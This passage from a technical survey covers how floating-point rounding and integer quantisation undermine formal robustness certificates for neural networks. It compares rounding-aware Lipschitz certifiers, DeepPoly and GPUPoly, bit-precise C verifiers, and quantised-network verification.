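The total allowance is about 38u, so the condition becomes 1 − 2ε − 38u > 0 and the certified radius shrinks by half the allowance. In float32 the allowance is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the certified radius is just under 0.499999. In float16 the allowance is 0.019 and the radius is about 0.491.

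The allowance is larger than necessary. At ε = 0.4999999 the smallest real margin is 2 × 10⁻⁷, far below the allowance of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the certifier rejects the input even though the float32 program is robust. All the weights are 0, 1 or −1, so every multiplication is exact, and near the closest tie the three additions that round can change the margin by at most 2.5u, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The allowance still includes multiplication error because the certifier computes it using only the sizes and norms of the matrices.

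For the one-input network with the constant 2²⁴, E is about 4 both at the centre and over the ball. The executed margin at the centre is only 1.75, so the certifier rejects every radius. Rejection is correct at ε = 0.5, where the real-number proof gave a false certificate, but too strict below 0.25, where the float32 program is robust.

### Spectral norms in float64

The condition is sound only if the values it uses for ‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖ are true upper bounds. The Dafny-verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues computes such bounds by Gram iteration in exact fractions, which took 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm also give upper bounds, but they are too loose to use instead. On these models they overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, which compounds to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ over all the layers.

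Murray computes the slowest step, the product MᵀM, in float64 and uses exact fractions for the rest. Each entry of the product is a dot product, so the same γₙ bounds its error. The error matrix has norm at most γₚ‖M‖_F², where p is the number of rows of M and ‖M‖_F is its Frobenius norm. The spectral norm of the exact product can exceed that of the computed product by at most this amount. The certifier adds this bound at each step before taking the square root, so the final result is never below the true norm.

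The program can also work with MMᵀ when it is smaller than MᵀM. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, MMᵀ is 512 by 512, while MᵀM is 3,072 by 3,072. Computing all the norms for that network now takes 19.5 seconds, and they agree with the exact-fraction bounds to within 4 parts in 10¹¹.

### What the allowance costs

Murray tested the certifier on six fully connected float32 networks, all trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Three are the image classifiers of Tobler and colleagues. HIGGS is a physics data set with 28 measurements per example and two classes. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other. The figures are verified robust accuracy on the full test sets:

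| Model | ε (l2) | Real-number check | With rounding allowance | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

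The certifier also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found against the exact-fraction certifier. On the three altered models, which have huge biases, it certified nothing at the standard radii. The altered MNIST model has 128 biases of a million each in its last hidden layer, so u‖b‖ alone adds about 0.67 to the deviation, even before the rounding error from using these large values in the final dot products. The attack had refuted only 24 of that model's 9,549 certificates. Some of the others may have been true, but the certifier rejects them all because it cannot distinguish them from the false ones.

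CIFAR-10 is the exception among the ordinary models, with its share of certified images, whether or not the label is correct, falling from 46.12% to 18.90%. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage points, so Murray attributes the difference to the task rather than the network's size. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while L·ε, which the real-number check already subtracts, grows with ε. A CIFAR-10 input has many pixels and a length of about 29, and ε is small, so the length is 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance is 1.09 times L·ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST.

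That explanation is probably incomplete. The ratio of input length to ε is about six times larger for CIFAR-10, but the relative allowance is about fourteen times larger. The first layer also sums 3,072 products per unit instead of 784, which makes γₙ about four times larger there. In Murray's own experiments, widening the hidden layers of a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

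### Measuring instead of assuming the worst

Much of the allowance is overestimation that accumulates over the layers, so before deployment a user can measure the rounding error instead. The certifier runs the network at the centre of the ball in both float32 and float64 and compares the vectors in the last hidden layer. The measured difference plus the worst-case float64 error, which is tiny, is a valid bound on how far float32 departed from the real-number network at that input.

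Each r_ℓ is a product of worst cases, so it is usually far larger than the lengths of the vectors that actually occur. The certifier cannot measure every input in the ball, but it can replace r_ℓ with the length it measured at the centre, plus the furthest that a change of size ε in the input can move that layer, plus the float64 error. The proof works with any valid upper bound on the lengths, and only the lengths have changed, so the resulting bound over the ball still holds for every order of addition.

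These measurements recover more than half of the verified robust accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 and four-fifths of that lost on HIGGS. They also increase the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image on a laptop from 5.7 to 14.3 milliseconds.

Relying on the test still requires trusting some software. Rocq checks the theory, apart from a few standard facts about spectral norms that Murray takes as axioms, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. Murray used generative AI to develop both. For the proofs, it is enough to audit the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, because Rocq checks the steps in between. The real-number part of the Python code exactly reproduces the outputs of the Dafny-verified certifier on the three image models.

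### How DeepPoly and DeepZ account for rounding

Older verifiers account for rounding inside the analysis. In the floating-point version of DeepPoly that Singh and colleagues describe, every coefficient in a formula is an interval whose ends are rounded outwards. To substitute one layer into the next, DeepPoly needs the sign of each coefficient. If a coefficient's interval contains both positive and negative values, DeepPoly drops the formula for that unit and uses the unit's numerical range. Rounding can also tilt a line so that it cuts through the sigmoid or tanh curve it should enclose, and DeepPoly then uses the numerical range as well.

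DeepZ, an earlier tool from the same group, represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error variables, and widens the result to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues show that for a plain sum of constants, both methods reduce to intervals computed in the verifier's own order of addition. DeepZ's intervals are slightly wider but can still miss the result of adding in another order. In the experiments, DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refined versions detected a trigger in a network of medium difficulty that the other six configurations missed. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, and all four failed on the sum of 512 ones.

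GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on graphics processors, is part of ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich. It rounds its own arithmetic outwards and moves every product one more floating-point step outwards to allow for the network's rounding. Its developers claim that this covers every order of addition, and Murray takes the claim as given. One step per product seems too little. If the analysis adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, the extra steps reduce the lower bound from 512 to about 508, but a program that starts with 2⁵³ returns 0, which is outside the interval.

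GPUPoly certifies execution in whichever format its own analysis uses. As shipped, its float32 mode proved almost nothing on four of the five image models, because the analysis itself loses too much precision. Murray therefore built a more generous version that analyses in float64 and charges each product for float32 rounding. This version undercharges for additions, so it is not sound for float32, and the error favours GPUPoly. Its verified robust accuracy was:

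| Model | Real-number bound | Float32, generous version | Float32, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly's bounds are better than the Lipschitz check over the real numbers but much worse once rounding is included. Murray attributes this to where each method allows for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product in the analysis, and the widening compounds as the formulas pass back through the layers, whereas the Lipschitz method subtracts one number from the margin at the end. The Lipschitz method is also faster, at 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor compared with 92 to 547 on a data-centre GPU. Its time excludes computing the norms, which takes up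 to a minute and a half per image model.

The comparison is biased in both directions. GPUPoly works with l-infinity boxes, and Murray gave it boxes that fit inside the l2 balls, so it had a smaller region to verify. But every network in the test was trained for small Lipschitz constants, which favors the method that relies on those constants. Networks trained for interval or linear bounds might give a different ranking. At float64, neither method loses any certificates to rounding.

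### Why float16 fails

At float16, the Lipschitz certifier certifies no input of any model, and the generous version of GPUPoly also proves nothing. For a digit classifier's first layer, γₙ is 0.47, so the bound allows for an error of almost half in every weight. For the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, n·u is 1.5 and γₙ is about 3.5, and the certifier rejects the model outright. The two-input network still gets a radius of 0.491 in float16 because its dot products have only two terms.

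As precision falls, the bound becomes too loose to certify the networks long before rounding makes them lose robustness. Murray's float16 counterexamples lie at radii below 0.01, well under the standard ε of every model. Many accelerators also multiply in float16 but add the products in float32, which removes most of the error that γₙ allows for. Murray expects that modelling this would make certificates possible at low precision, but has not done it.

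### Tighter error analyses

Numerical analysts have studied the same errors without robustness in mind. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, prove that the output a program computes is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. With ReLU, the relative change to each weight is at most about n·u, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Activations such as tanh add a term to this bound for their own rounding error.

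The worst case requires all n errors to push in the same direction. If the errors average zero and are independent in a certain sense, Beuzeville and colleagues can replace n with λ√n, where a larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold. For 784 inputs, √n is 28. In their experiments on networks trained on Fashion MNIST, bounds of this kind came much closer to the measured errors than the worst case did. But they used λ = 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing because the probability it gives is negative. For their fully connected network, with about 900,000 weights, a failure probability of one in a thousand requires λ to be about 6.5, which makes the factor 183 instead of 784.

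A certificate cannot simply use the smaller factor. The assumption of independent errors holds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, but ordinary hardware rounds to the nearest representable number. The probability also applies to a single input, while a certificate covers every input in the ball, including those an attacker selects because their rounding errors line up. Jia and Rinard found their false certificates by searching for such inputs.

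El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, treat each unit's error separately instead of combining the errors into one length. They show that a unit's relative error is proportional to the condition number of its dot product. This is the sum of the absolute products divided by the absolute value of their sum. For x₁ + x₂ it is 3 at the input (1, −0.5) and 1,999 at (1, −0.999). Their method computes a layer in low precision, estimates the condition numbers from the result and recomputes only the sensitive units in higher precision. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks, this often gave better accuracy than using one precision throughout, for the same amount of computation.

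This detail is hard to extend to a ball, because a unit's condition number is infinite where its sum passes through zero, and many units change sign in a ball large enough to be interesting. Murray's bounds on absolute error avoid this problem. Both numerical analyses also treat one input at a time and assume that nothing overflows. They do cover activations computed with rounding, which Murray's theorem excludes, though Murray expects that sigmoid and tanh would add only one more term to the bound.

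## Verifying the implementation itself

Murray's certifier rejects the one-input network with the constant 2²⁴ at every radius, although the float32 program is robust at every radius below 0.25. A verifier can also prove robustness for the program directly, without analyzing the real-number network, and this method can find the 0.25 bound.

### The implementation gap

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier checks and the one that runs. A developer trains a network f in a framework such as PyTorch and exports it to ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks. The verifier proves a property of the exported network f*. Nothing translates f* back into f, yet most verification papers assume that the guarantee extends to f.

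An ONNX file lists the operators, their connections and the weights, but it does not specify the order in which a matrix product adds its terms or whether a convolution uses the Winograd method. In September 2024, the documentation for the convolution operator gave no formula and said only that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For several other operators, it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Two programs can therefore both implement the same file correctly and return different scores. PyTorch and Keras let a user fix the algorithm, but ONNX Runtime does not. A working group has begun to draft a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

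The file that states the property has similar weaknesses. VNN-COMP problems are written in VNN-LIB, a language based on linear arithmetic over the real numbers, so a problem cannot require x′ to be a float32 vector. In early 2025 VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning, which made it impossible to prove that a tool reads it correctly. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users state properties at a higher level and translate them for existing verifiers. In published examples of the same robustness property for digit images, CAISAR declares the pixels as float64 and Vehicle declares them as rationals. The float64 declaration helps only if the receiving verifier also follows float64 rules.

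A verifier can close the gap by checking the actual program, or developers can close it by making sure that whatever holds for the verified network also holds for its implementation.

### The network as a C program

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, researchers at Manchester and Newcastle checked the program. They converted networks to plain C with onnx2c and keras2c, two tools made for microcontrollers. Unlike an ONNX file, the C code spells out every operation and its order. The property then becomes a question about which lines of the program can run. For local robustness, the program would do the following:

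1. Give every input an arbitrary float32 value.
2. Discard the run if the values lie outside the ball.
3. Compute the scores.
4. Call an error function if a competing class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

A software verifier checks ordinary C programs. It either proves that no input makes the program call the error function or produces an input that does. It follows the IEEE 754 rules for each operation, so the proof does not involve the real-number network.

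The activation SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with x over the real numbers. In float32, rounding can make it decrease slightly, as it does from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A software verifier can therefore refute the claim that the C code for SoftSign never decreases, even though a proof of the same claim over the real numbers is correct.

Bit-precise verification takes a lot of computation. A verifier typically describes each operation as a circuit of logic gates and passes the combined formula to a solver. One float32 multiplication needs thousands of gates, and a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 multiplications. The solver also can't use the algebra and linear programming that make real-number verification fast.

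The proof covers the C source under the assumed rules. If a compiler then fuses a multiplication with an addition, or a GPU library replaces the loop, the proof no longer covers the program that runs. The approach therefore suits small devices that run the generated code unchanged.

### What software verifiers can solve

The researchers tested eight software verifiers on their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Its 912 C programs, 450 safe and 462 with a violation, range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For functions of one number, the researchers determined whether the program was safe by testing every float32 input. They built most of the other programs so that they knew the answer in advance. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program, and ran with the settings its developers had chosen for SV-COMP, the annual software verification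 competition.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The errors of CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were all false alarms about safe programs. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious for certification, because it reported unsafe programs as safe.

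Many of the false alarms involve functions such as the exponential, which C programs take from the standard mathematics library. The C standard doesn't fix the last digits of these functions' results, and verifiers often lack a description of the functions. The researchers added the source code of one such library, MUSL, to the 180 programs that call it. This removed almost all the wrong verdicts of CBMC and Pinaka. CPAChecker and PeSCo returned more verdicts, but most of them were wrong.

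The tools often fail on very small networks. The average tool solved 42% of the programs that contain a single layer of at most ten units, and fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. One category resembles local robustness verification. Its networks have two to four inputs and a known Lipschitz constant of 1, and the safe programs ask whether the output stays below a limit when each input moves by at most 0.1. This follows directly from the Lipschitz constant. ESBMC proved it for some networks with four units per layer (fewer than 80 parameters), but for none with eight or more.

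Another 331 programs come from two VNN-COMP benchmarks with 64 to 512 hidden units per network. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven tools solved none. The correct answers are also less certain here. For the 125 safe programs, the researchers relied on real-number verifiers, since nobody can test every input. For the violations, they ran the reported counterexamples through the C code and removed two of the 208 properties because none of their counterexamples still worked.

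Software verifiers can have faults too. The researchers also develop ESBMC, and they ran old versions of it on the benchmark. A faulty proof method had produced as many as 295 wrong verdicts, and nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version of ESBMC made no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 without an error.

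At these sizes, software verification is useful for checking an activation function or a single small layer in the form that will run, but it is far from being able to certify an image classifier.

### Rounding as linear constraints

Mixed-integer programming can handle floating-point programs without describing every gate. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues uses exact equations for each layer. An encoding for the program can replace each exact equation with a range. If s is the computed sum of x and y, and e limits the rounding error, the solver receives the constraints

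(x + y) − e ≤ s ≤ (x + y) + e.

Every result that the program can return satisfies these constraints, so a positive minimum margin proves that the program is robust. The method is therefore sound, but it is incomplete because the constraints also allow results that the program never returns.

In the one-input network, adding 2²⁴ to x can cause a rounding error of up to 1, so the constraints allow the score of A to be anywhere between about x − 1 and x + 1. At the centre 1.25 with ε = 0.5, the smallest margin is then about −0.5, and the solver issues no certificate. This is correct, because the program changes its label at 0.75. With ε = 0.2, the smallest margin is about −0.2, so the solver again issues no certificate, although the program is robust there.

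Murray describes FMIPVerify, a verifier of this type that Yang and colleagues presented in 2024. Its test networks classify MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. They are about a tenth of the size of Murray's networks, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. The number of roundings probably explains part of this size limit. If every operation gets its own range, a unit with 784 inputs needs more than 1,500 ranges, whereas the real-number encoding needs one equation.

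The constraints account only for rounding in the network. A solver that computes in float64 can still solve them incorrectly, as the attack on MIPVerify showed, so it also needs to round outward or produce a proof that is then checked.

### One graph, several number systems

*TorchLean* (2026) addresses the gap between the verified file and the network. The developer writes the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch. The framework turns it into a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix product or ReLU, with a fixed output shape. The graph does not fix the number type, so Lean can interpret the same graph over the real numbers, float32, intervals, or pairs of linear bounds like those of CROWN.

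At x = 0.75, the same graph of the one-input network gives class A a score of 0.75 over the real numbers and 0 in float32, so a theorem about the graph has to specify the number system. Carrying a proof from the real numbers to float32 still requires proving a bound on the difference, such as the rounding allowance of the previous section. The framework supplies a model of rounding for such proofs and an executable float32 implementation.

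Its developers proved that the framework's automatic differentiation computes the correct derivatives of the graph for the supported operations. They also proved that a faster, fused way to compute attention, the central operation of language models, equals its standard definition. For robustness, an outside tool such as a CROWN verifier can produce the bounds, and Lean checks them against the graph before accepting them. This protects against faults in the outside tool and against verifying a network with the wrong padding or attention mask.

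The guarantee does not cover the GPU kernels that Lean calls when a network runs on Nvidia hardware. These kernels are written outside Lean, and the developers label them as an unverified boundary. A float32 theorem about the graph applies to the running network only if the kernels return the same numbers as the float32 interpretation. Schlögl and colleagues found that a single GPU can return several different outputs for the same input, so this assumption can be false.

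### Making the machine match the proof

The other fix is to change the machine so that it returns exactly what the real-number network returns. Premise 3 would then be true, and existing real-number certificates would apply to the program.

Software that computes with exact fractions can do this, but it is too slow for most uses. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes computing only as much of each number as the network needs. For example, ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input, so if the leading part of a sum is −3 and the remainder cannot exceed 1, the program can output 0 and skip the rest of the sum.

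Their software stores a number as a list of small floating-point blocks, starting with the most significant. In the one-input network, such a list can hold 2²⁴ and 0.75 as separate blocks, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0.75 instead of 0. Kushner and colleagues counted how many 8-bit blocks an example image classifier needed for each comparison:

| Layers | Comparisons | Average blocks | Needed more than one block | Most blocks needed |
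|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | 5,290,000 | 1.004 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3,630,000 | 1.229 | 18.3% | 1,151 |

Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is harder because it compares numbers with each other. The very long cases were exact ties, where two different calculations produce the same number. The program cannot confirm that the two results are equal until it has read both to the end.

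The planned hardware would work one digit at a time from the left. Ordinary binary addition cannot do that, because a carry from the last digit can change the first. The algorithm that Kushner and colleagues build on avoids this by allowing the digits −1, 0 and 1. It keeps a small running total i, which starts as the sum of the two leading digits. At each step it reads the next digits a and b and computes

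j = 2i + a + b.

The algorithm outputs 1 if j is above 2, −1 if j is below −2, and 0 otherwise. The new running total is j minus four times the output digit. The output digits represent half of the sum. For 0.5 and −0.25, the algorithm outputs 0, 0, 1, which represents 0.125. Later digits can reduce this to zero but never below it, so it is already certain that a ReLU unit will pass the sum through unchanged.

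The software version exists, but Kushner and colleagues report that it has significant overhead, and the hardware is unfinished. They also plan to compute the leading digits three times, because radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in the machine and invalidate any guarantee about the network.

Requiring all machines to round in the same way is a smaller change. The developer chooses one algorithm and one order of addition for every sum, which all machines must follow. With correctly rounded operations, all machines then return identical bits, so F_E(x′) contains a single label. An interval verifier that follows the same order is sound for all of them. The main drawback is speed, since machines can no longer use whichever algorithm runs fastest on their own hardware.

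Activations such as tanh need the same treatment. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the IEEE 754 standard only recommends correct rounding for these functions, and mainstream compilers use approximations. The CORE-MATH library provides correctly rounded versions, but its float32 sine and cosine need 128-bit arithmetic.

A real-number certificate can be false for an implementation even if its execution is reproducible. When its terms are added from left to right in float32, the one-input network gives the same wrong label at 0.75 on every machine that follows the standard. Reproducibility helps by leaving only one program to verify.

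### A provable network for every robust classifier

Bit-precise proofs are hard for existing networks but easy for some others. An interval verifier that repeats the program's operations in the same order is sound for that program even if it rounds both ends of each interval to the nearest representable number, as the program does, instead of rounding outward.

For the one-input network on the ball from 1.05 to 1.45, adding 2²⁴ rounds both ends to 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting it leaves the interval [2, 2]. The margin is exactly 1.75, which proves that the program is robust on this ball. The same calculation works for every radius below 0.25, the program's true radius. Interval analysis is exact here because rounding maps the whole ball to a single number.

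Hwang and colleagues use steps of this kind to prove a theorem. Suppose that a classifier, which can be any function, takes floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 and is locally robust, for some l-infinity ε, at every input in a set D. Then there is a floating-point neural network that gives the same label as the classifier at every input in D, and interval analysis alone proves that the network is robust there for the same ε. The theorem covers float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64, and correctly rounded versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and other common activations.

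It follows from a stronger result. For any real function on these inputs, there is a floating-point network whose interval on every box runs exactly from the smallest value of the rounded function to the largest.

Earlier theorems of this type, for real-number networks, are weaker because they require a continuous target function and guarantee only an arbitrarily close approximation to it. Later work proved that exact intervals are impossible over the real numbers even for some simple piecewise linear functions. The floating-point version can be exact because it has only finitely many inputs.

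The real-number proofs do not carry over. One of them uses a small ReLU network that returns the smaller of two numbers x and y:

½ (ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

In the three-digit toy format, with x = 4 and y = 0.25, both x + y and x − y round to 4, so the network returns 0 instead of 0.25. Hwang and colleagues therefore had to design new building blocks that use rounding errors to separate inputs on either side of a threshold. As a result, their theorem holds even for networks without activation functions. Over the real numbers, such a network can compute only a linear function plus a constant. In float32 it can produce steps, as the one-input network does on its ball, where ReLU has no effect.

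On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the best provably robust ones are below 63%, according to Hwang and colleagues. One possible explanation was that networks simple enough for interval proofs cannot represent a good classifier. The theorem rules this out for floating-point networks, as the earlier theorems had for real-number ones. It does not provide a training method, because its construction starts from an existing robust classifier.

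The networks in the proof are also far too large to build for images. The construction represents a set of inputs by summing one small network for every box that fits inside the set. A single float32 input between −1 and 1 allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ boxes. For the 784 inputs of a digit image, the number of possible boxes has more than 14,000 digits. Smaller networks with the same property may exist, but the theorem does not bound their size.

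The guarantee also depends on the execution environment. Hwang and colleagues define every sum to run from left to right, and their construction relies on the rounding errors from that order. On a GPU that adds in a different order, the same weights may compute a different function, and the interval proof would no longer apply.

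## Integer and quantised networks

Integer addition never rounds, so a network that computes with integers avoids the dependence on the order of addition that limits Hwang and colleagues' theorem. Developers usually choose integers because they take less memory and energy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *QVIP* that Tesla designed its Full Self-Driving chip primarily to run networks with 8-bit integers.

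### One neuron in 8 bits

In a quantised network, an integer q stands for the real number s(q − z). The scale factor s is the gap between neighbouring values, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. To convert a real number v, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use

q = clamp(round(v/s) + z),

where clamping replaces a result outside the integer range with the nearest end of the range. Unsigned 8-bit integers run from 0 to 255 and signed ones from −128 to 127.

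Take a ReLU neuron with weights 0.834 and −0.467, bias 0.1 and input (0.6, −0.3). Its exact output is 0.7405. One possible choice of scales gives these integers:

| Quantity | Scale factor | Zero point | Integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0.6 and −0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 160 and 70 |
| Weights 0.834 and −0.467 | 0.01 | 0 | 83 and −47 |
| Bias 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Output | 0.02 | 0 | 0 to 255 |

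The machine then computes the output in four steps:

1. It subtracts the zero point from the inputs, which gives 60 and −30.
2. It adds the products and the bias in a wide register, the accumulator: 83 × 60 + (−47) × (−30) + 1,000 = 7,390. One unit of the accumulator is worth 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the total stands for 0.739.
3. It rescales the total to the output's scale. Multiplying by 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005 gives 36.95, which rounds to 37.
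4. It clamps the result to the range from 0 to 255. The output 37 stands for 0.74.

Clamping also applies ReLU, because it sets every negative total to 0. It adds an upper limit, here 255 × 0.02 = 5.1.

The accumulator has to be much wider than 8 bits. A sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs up to 2k + log₂n + 1 bits (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*). For 784 inputs of 8 bits this is 27 bits, so a 32-bit register is enough. If every scale is a power of two, the machine can rescale by shifting bits instead of multiplying. The verifiers in this section all assume this simpler arithmetic, with zero points of 0.

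### What integers cure and what they leave

The total 7,390 is exact and does not depend on the order of addition. Integer sums therefore do not vary with the number of cores, vector width or batch size, unless the accumulator overflows. If an 8-bit accumulator stays at its maximum of 127 when a sum is too large, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. An accumulator that wraps round gives the same result in every order, and that result is correct whenever the final total fits.

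The execution environment still has to specify how the machine rounds when it rescales. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, and Henzinger and colleagues round down. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, round towards zero and add the bias afterwards. For the neuron above, rounding down gives 36 instead of 37, so the output is 0.72 instead of 0.74.

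Quantisation also introduces much larger errors than float32 does. Converting the weights to integers changes the neuron's total from 0.7405 to 0.739, and rescaling can then change it by up to 0.01, half the output's scale factor. Storing 0.739 in float32 changes it by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, over 300,000 times less than the maximum rescaling error. In ordinary float32 networks, only images with a smallest margin of about 10⁻⁶ or less were at risk of a false certificate, but in a quantised network, images with margins of ordinary size are at risk too.

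Integer inputs do not make certificates reliable if the rest of the network runs in floating point. Murray refuted certificates for the altered models using only images with 8-bit pixel values.

### The property over integer inputs

Zhang and colleagues restate local robustness for integer vectors. Let x̂ be the quantised centre and r a whole number. The quantised network F̂ is locally robust at x̂ if

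for every integer vector x̂′ with ‖x̂′ − x̂‖ ≤ r: F̂(x̂′) = F̂(x̂).

For an image with 8-bit pixels, an l-infinity radius of r = 8 allows each value to change by up to 8 levels. The program can compute this distance exactly in integers, so rounding 8/255 no longer puts some images just outside the ball.

For other inputs, such as sensor readings, conversion to integers can increase the distance between two values. With a scale factor s = 0.01, the readings 0.604 and 0.629 differ by 2.5 steps, but they become 60 and 63, which differ by 3. To cover every reading within ε of the centre, the verifier has to use an integer radius of ε/s rounded down, plus 1.

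Quantisation can remove a positive margin. Over the real numbers, the two-input network from earlier sections is robust at centre (1, 0) with ε = 0.45, and its smallest margin is 0.1. In the quantised version, the inputs have a scale factor of 0.05 and the hidden units 0.4, so 3-bit hidden units cover the range from 0 to 2.8. Rescaling a hidden sum then means dividing it by 8 and rounding to the nearest integer, with ties to even. The scores stay in the accumulator, where the bias of 1 is exact.

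| Step | Centre (1, 0) | Input (1, −0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Integer inputs | 20, 0 | 20, −9 |
| Sum and difference of the inputs | 20, 20 | 11, 29 |
| Divided by 8 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.375, 3.625 |
| Rounded hidden units | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Scores of A and B | 1.8, 0.8 | 1.4, 1.6 |
| Quantised margin | 1 | −0.2 |
| Real-number margin | 1 | 0.1 |

The exact values of the two hidden units are 0.55 and 1.45, but they round to 0.4 and 1.6. Both errors of 0.15 reduce the margin. The quantised network labels (1, −0.45) as B, so a real-number certificate for ε = 0.45 does not hold for it. The quantised network is robust up to an integer radius of 8, which corresponds to ε = 0.4.

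Quantisation can also shrink the margin without changing the label. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with 4 fractional bits, the original network's scores are about 0.499 and 0.640. The quantised network's integer scores are 8 and 10, which represent 0.5 and 0.625, so the margin falls from 0.141 to 0.125.

### More bits do not always mean more robustness

Adding bits reduces the largest possible rounding error, so one might expect a network that is robust in 6 bits to be robust in 7. Giacobbe and colleagues designed a network with one input for which this fails. One of its scores comes from a short calculation: halve the input, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 3/2. For the input 3/2, with rounding towards zero, the results are:

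| Fractional bits | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Exact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

With one fractional bit, the first rounding lowers a value that is later subtracted, so the score is too high. With two bits, only the last step rounds, which makes the score too low. With three, the score is exact. The network is robust within radius 1 of the input 3/2 with one or three fractional bits, but not with two. Within radius 2 of the input 9/2, it is robust only with two.

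Their experiment on MNIST measured how often this matters. They trained a float32 classifier with 890 neurons and quantised it afterwards to between 6 and 10 bits, keeping the inputs at 8 bits. The verifier Reluplex decided robustness for the real-number network, and their own exact method decided it for each quantised one. They allowed changes of one grey level for 200 test images and two levels for another 100. All the methods finished on 244 of these images, which they divide as follows (converted here from percentages):

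| Bits | Both networks robust | Only real-number network robust | Only quantised network robust | Neither robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

In every case in the third column, a correct real-number certificate would be false for the quantised network. The 61 cases at 6 bits overstate how much robustness quantisation destroyed, because the 6-bit network mislabelled 65 of the 244 images before any perturbation. The figures appear to count a mislabelled image as not robust. If so, at least 52 of the 61 cases are ordinary classification errors. The 8-bit network mostly avoids this accuracy problem, but seven real-number certificates would still be false for it.

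Giacobbe and colleagues found that the share of images classified both correctly and robustly rose from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 bits, the same share as for the real-number network. Some individual images, however, were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

Of the 20 images on which both the real-number and the 10-bit network were vulnerable, four had a counterexample for the real-number network that did not fool the 10-bit one. A gradient-based attack run directly on the quantised network found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits.

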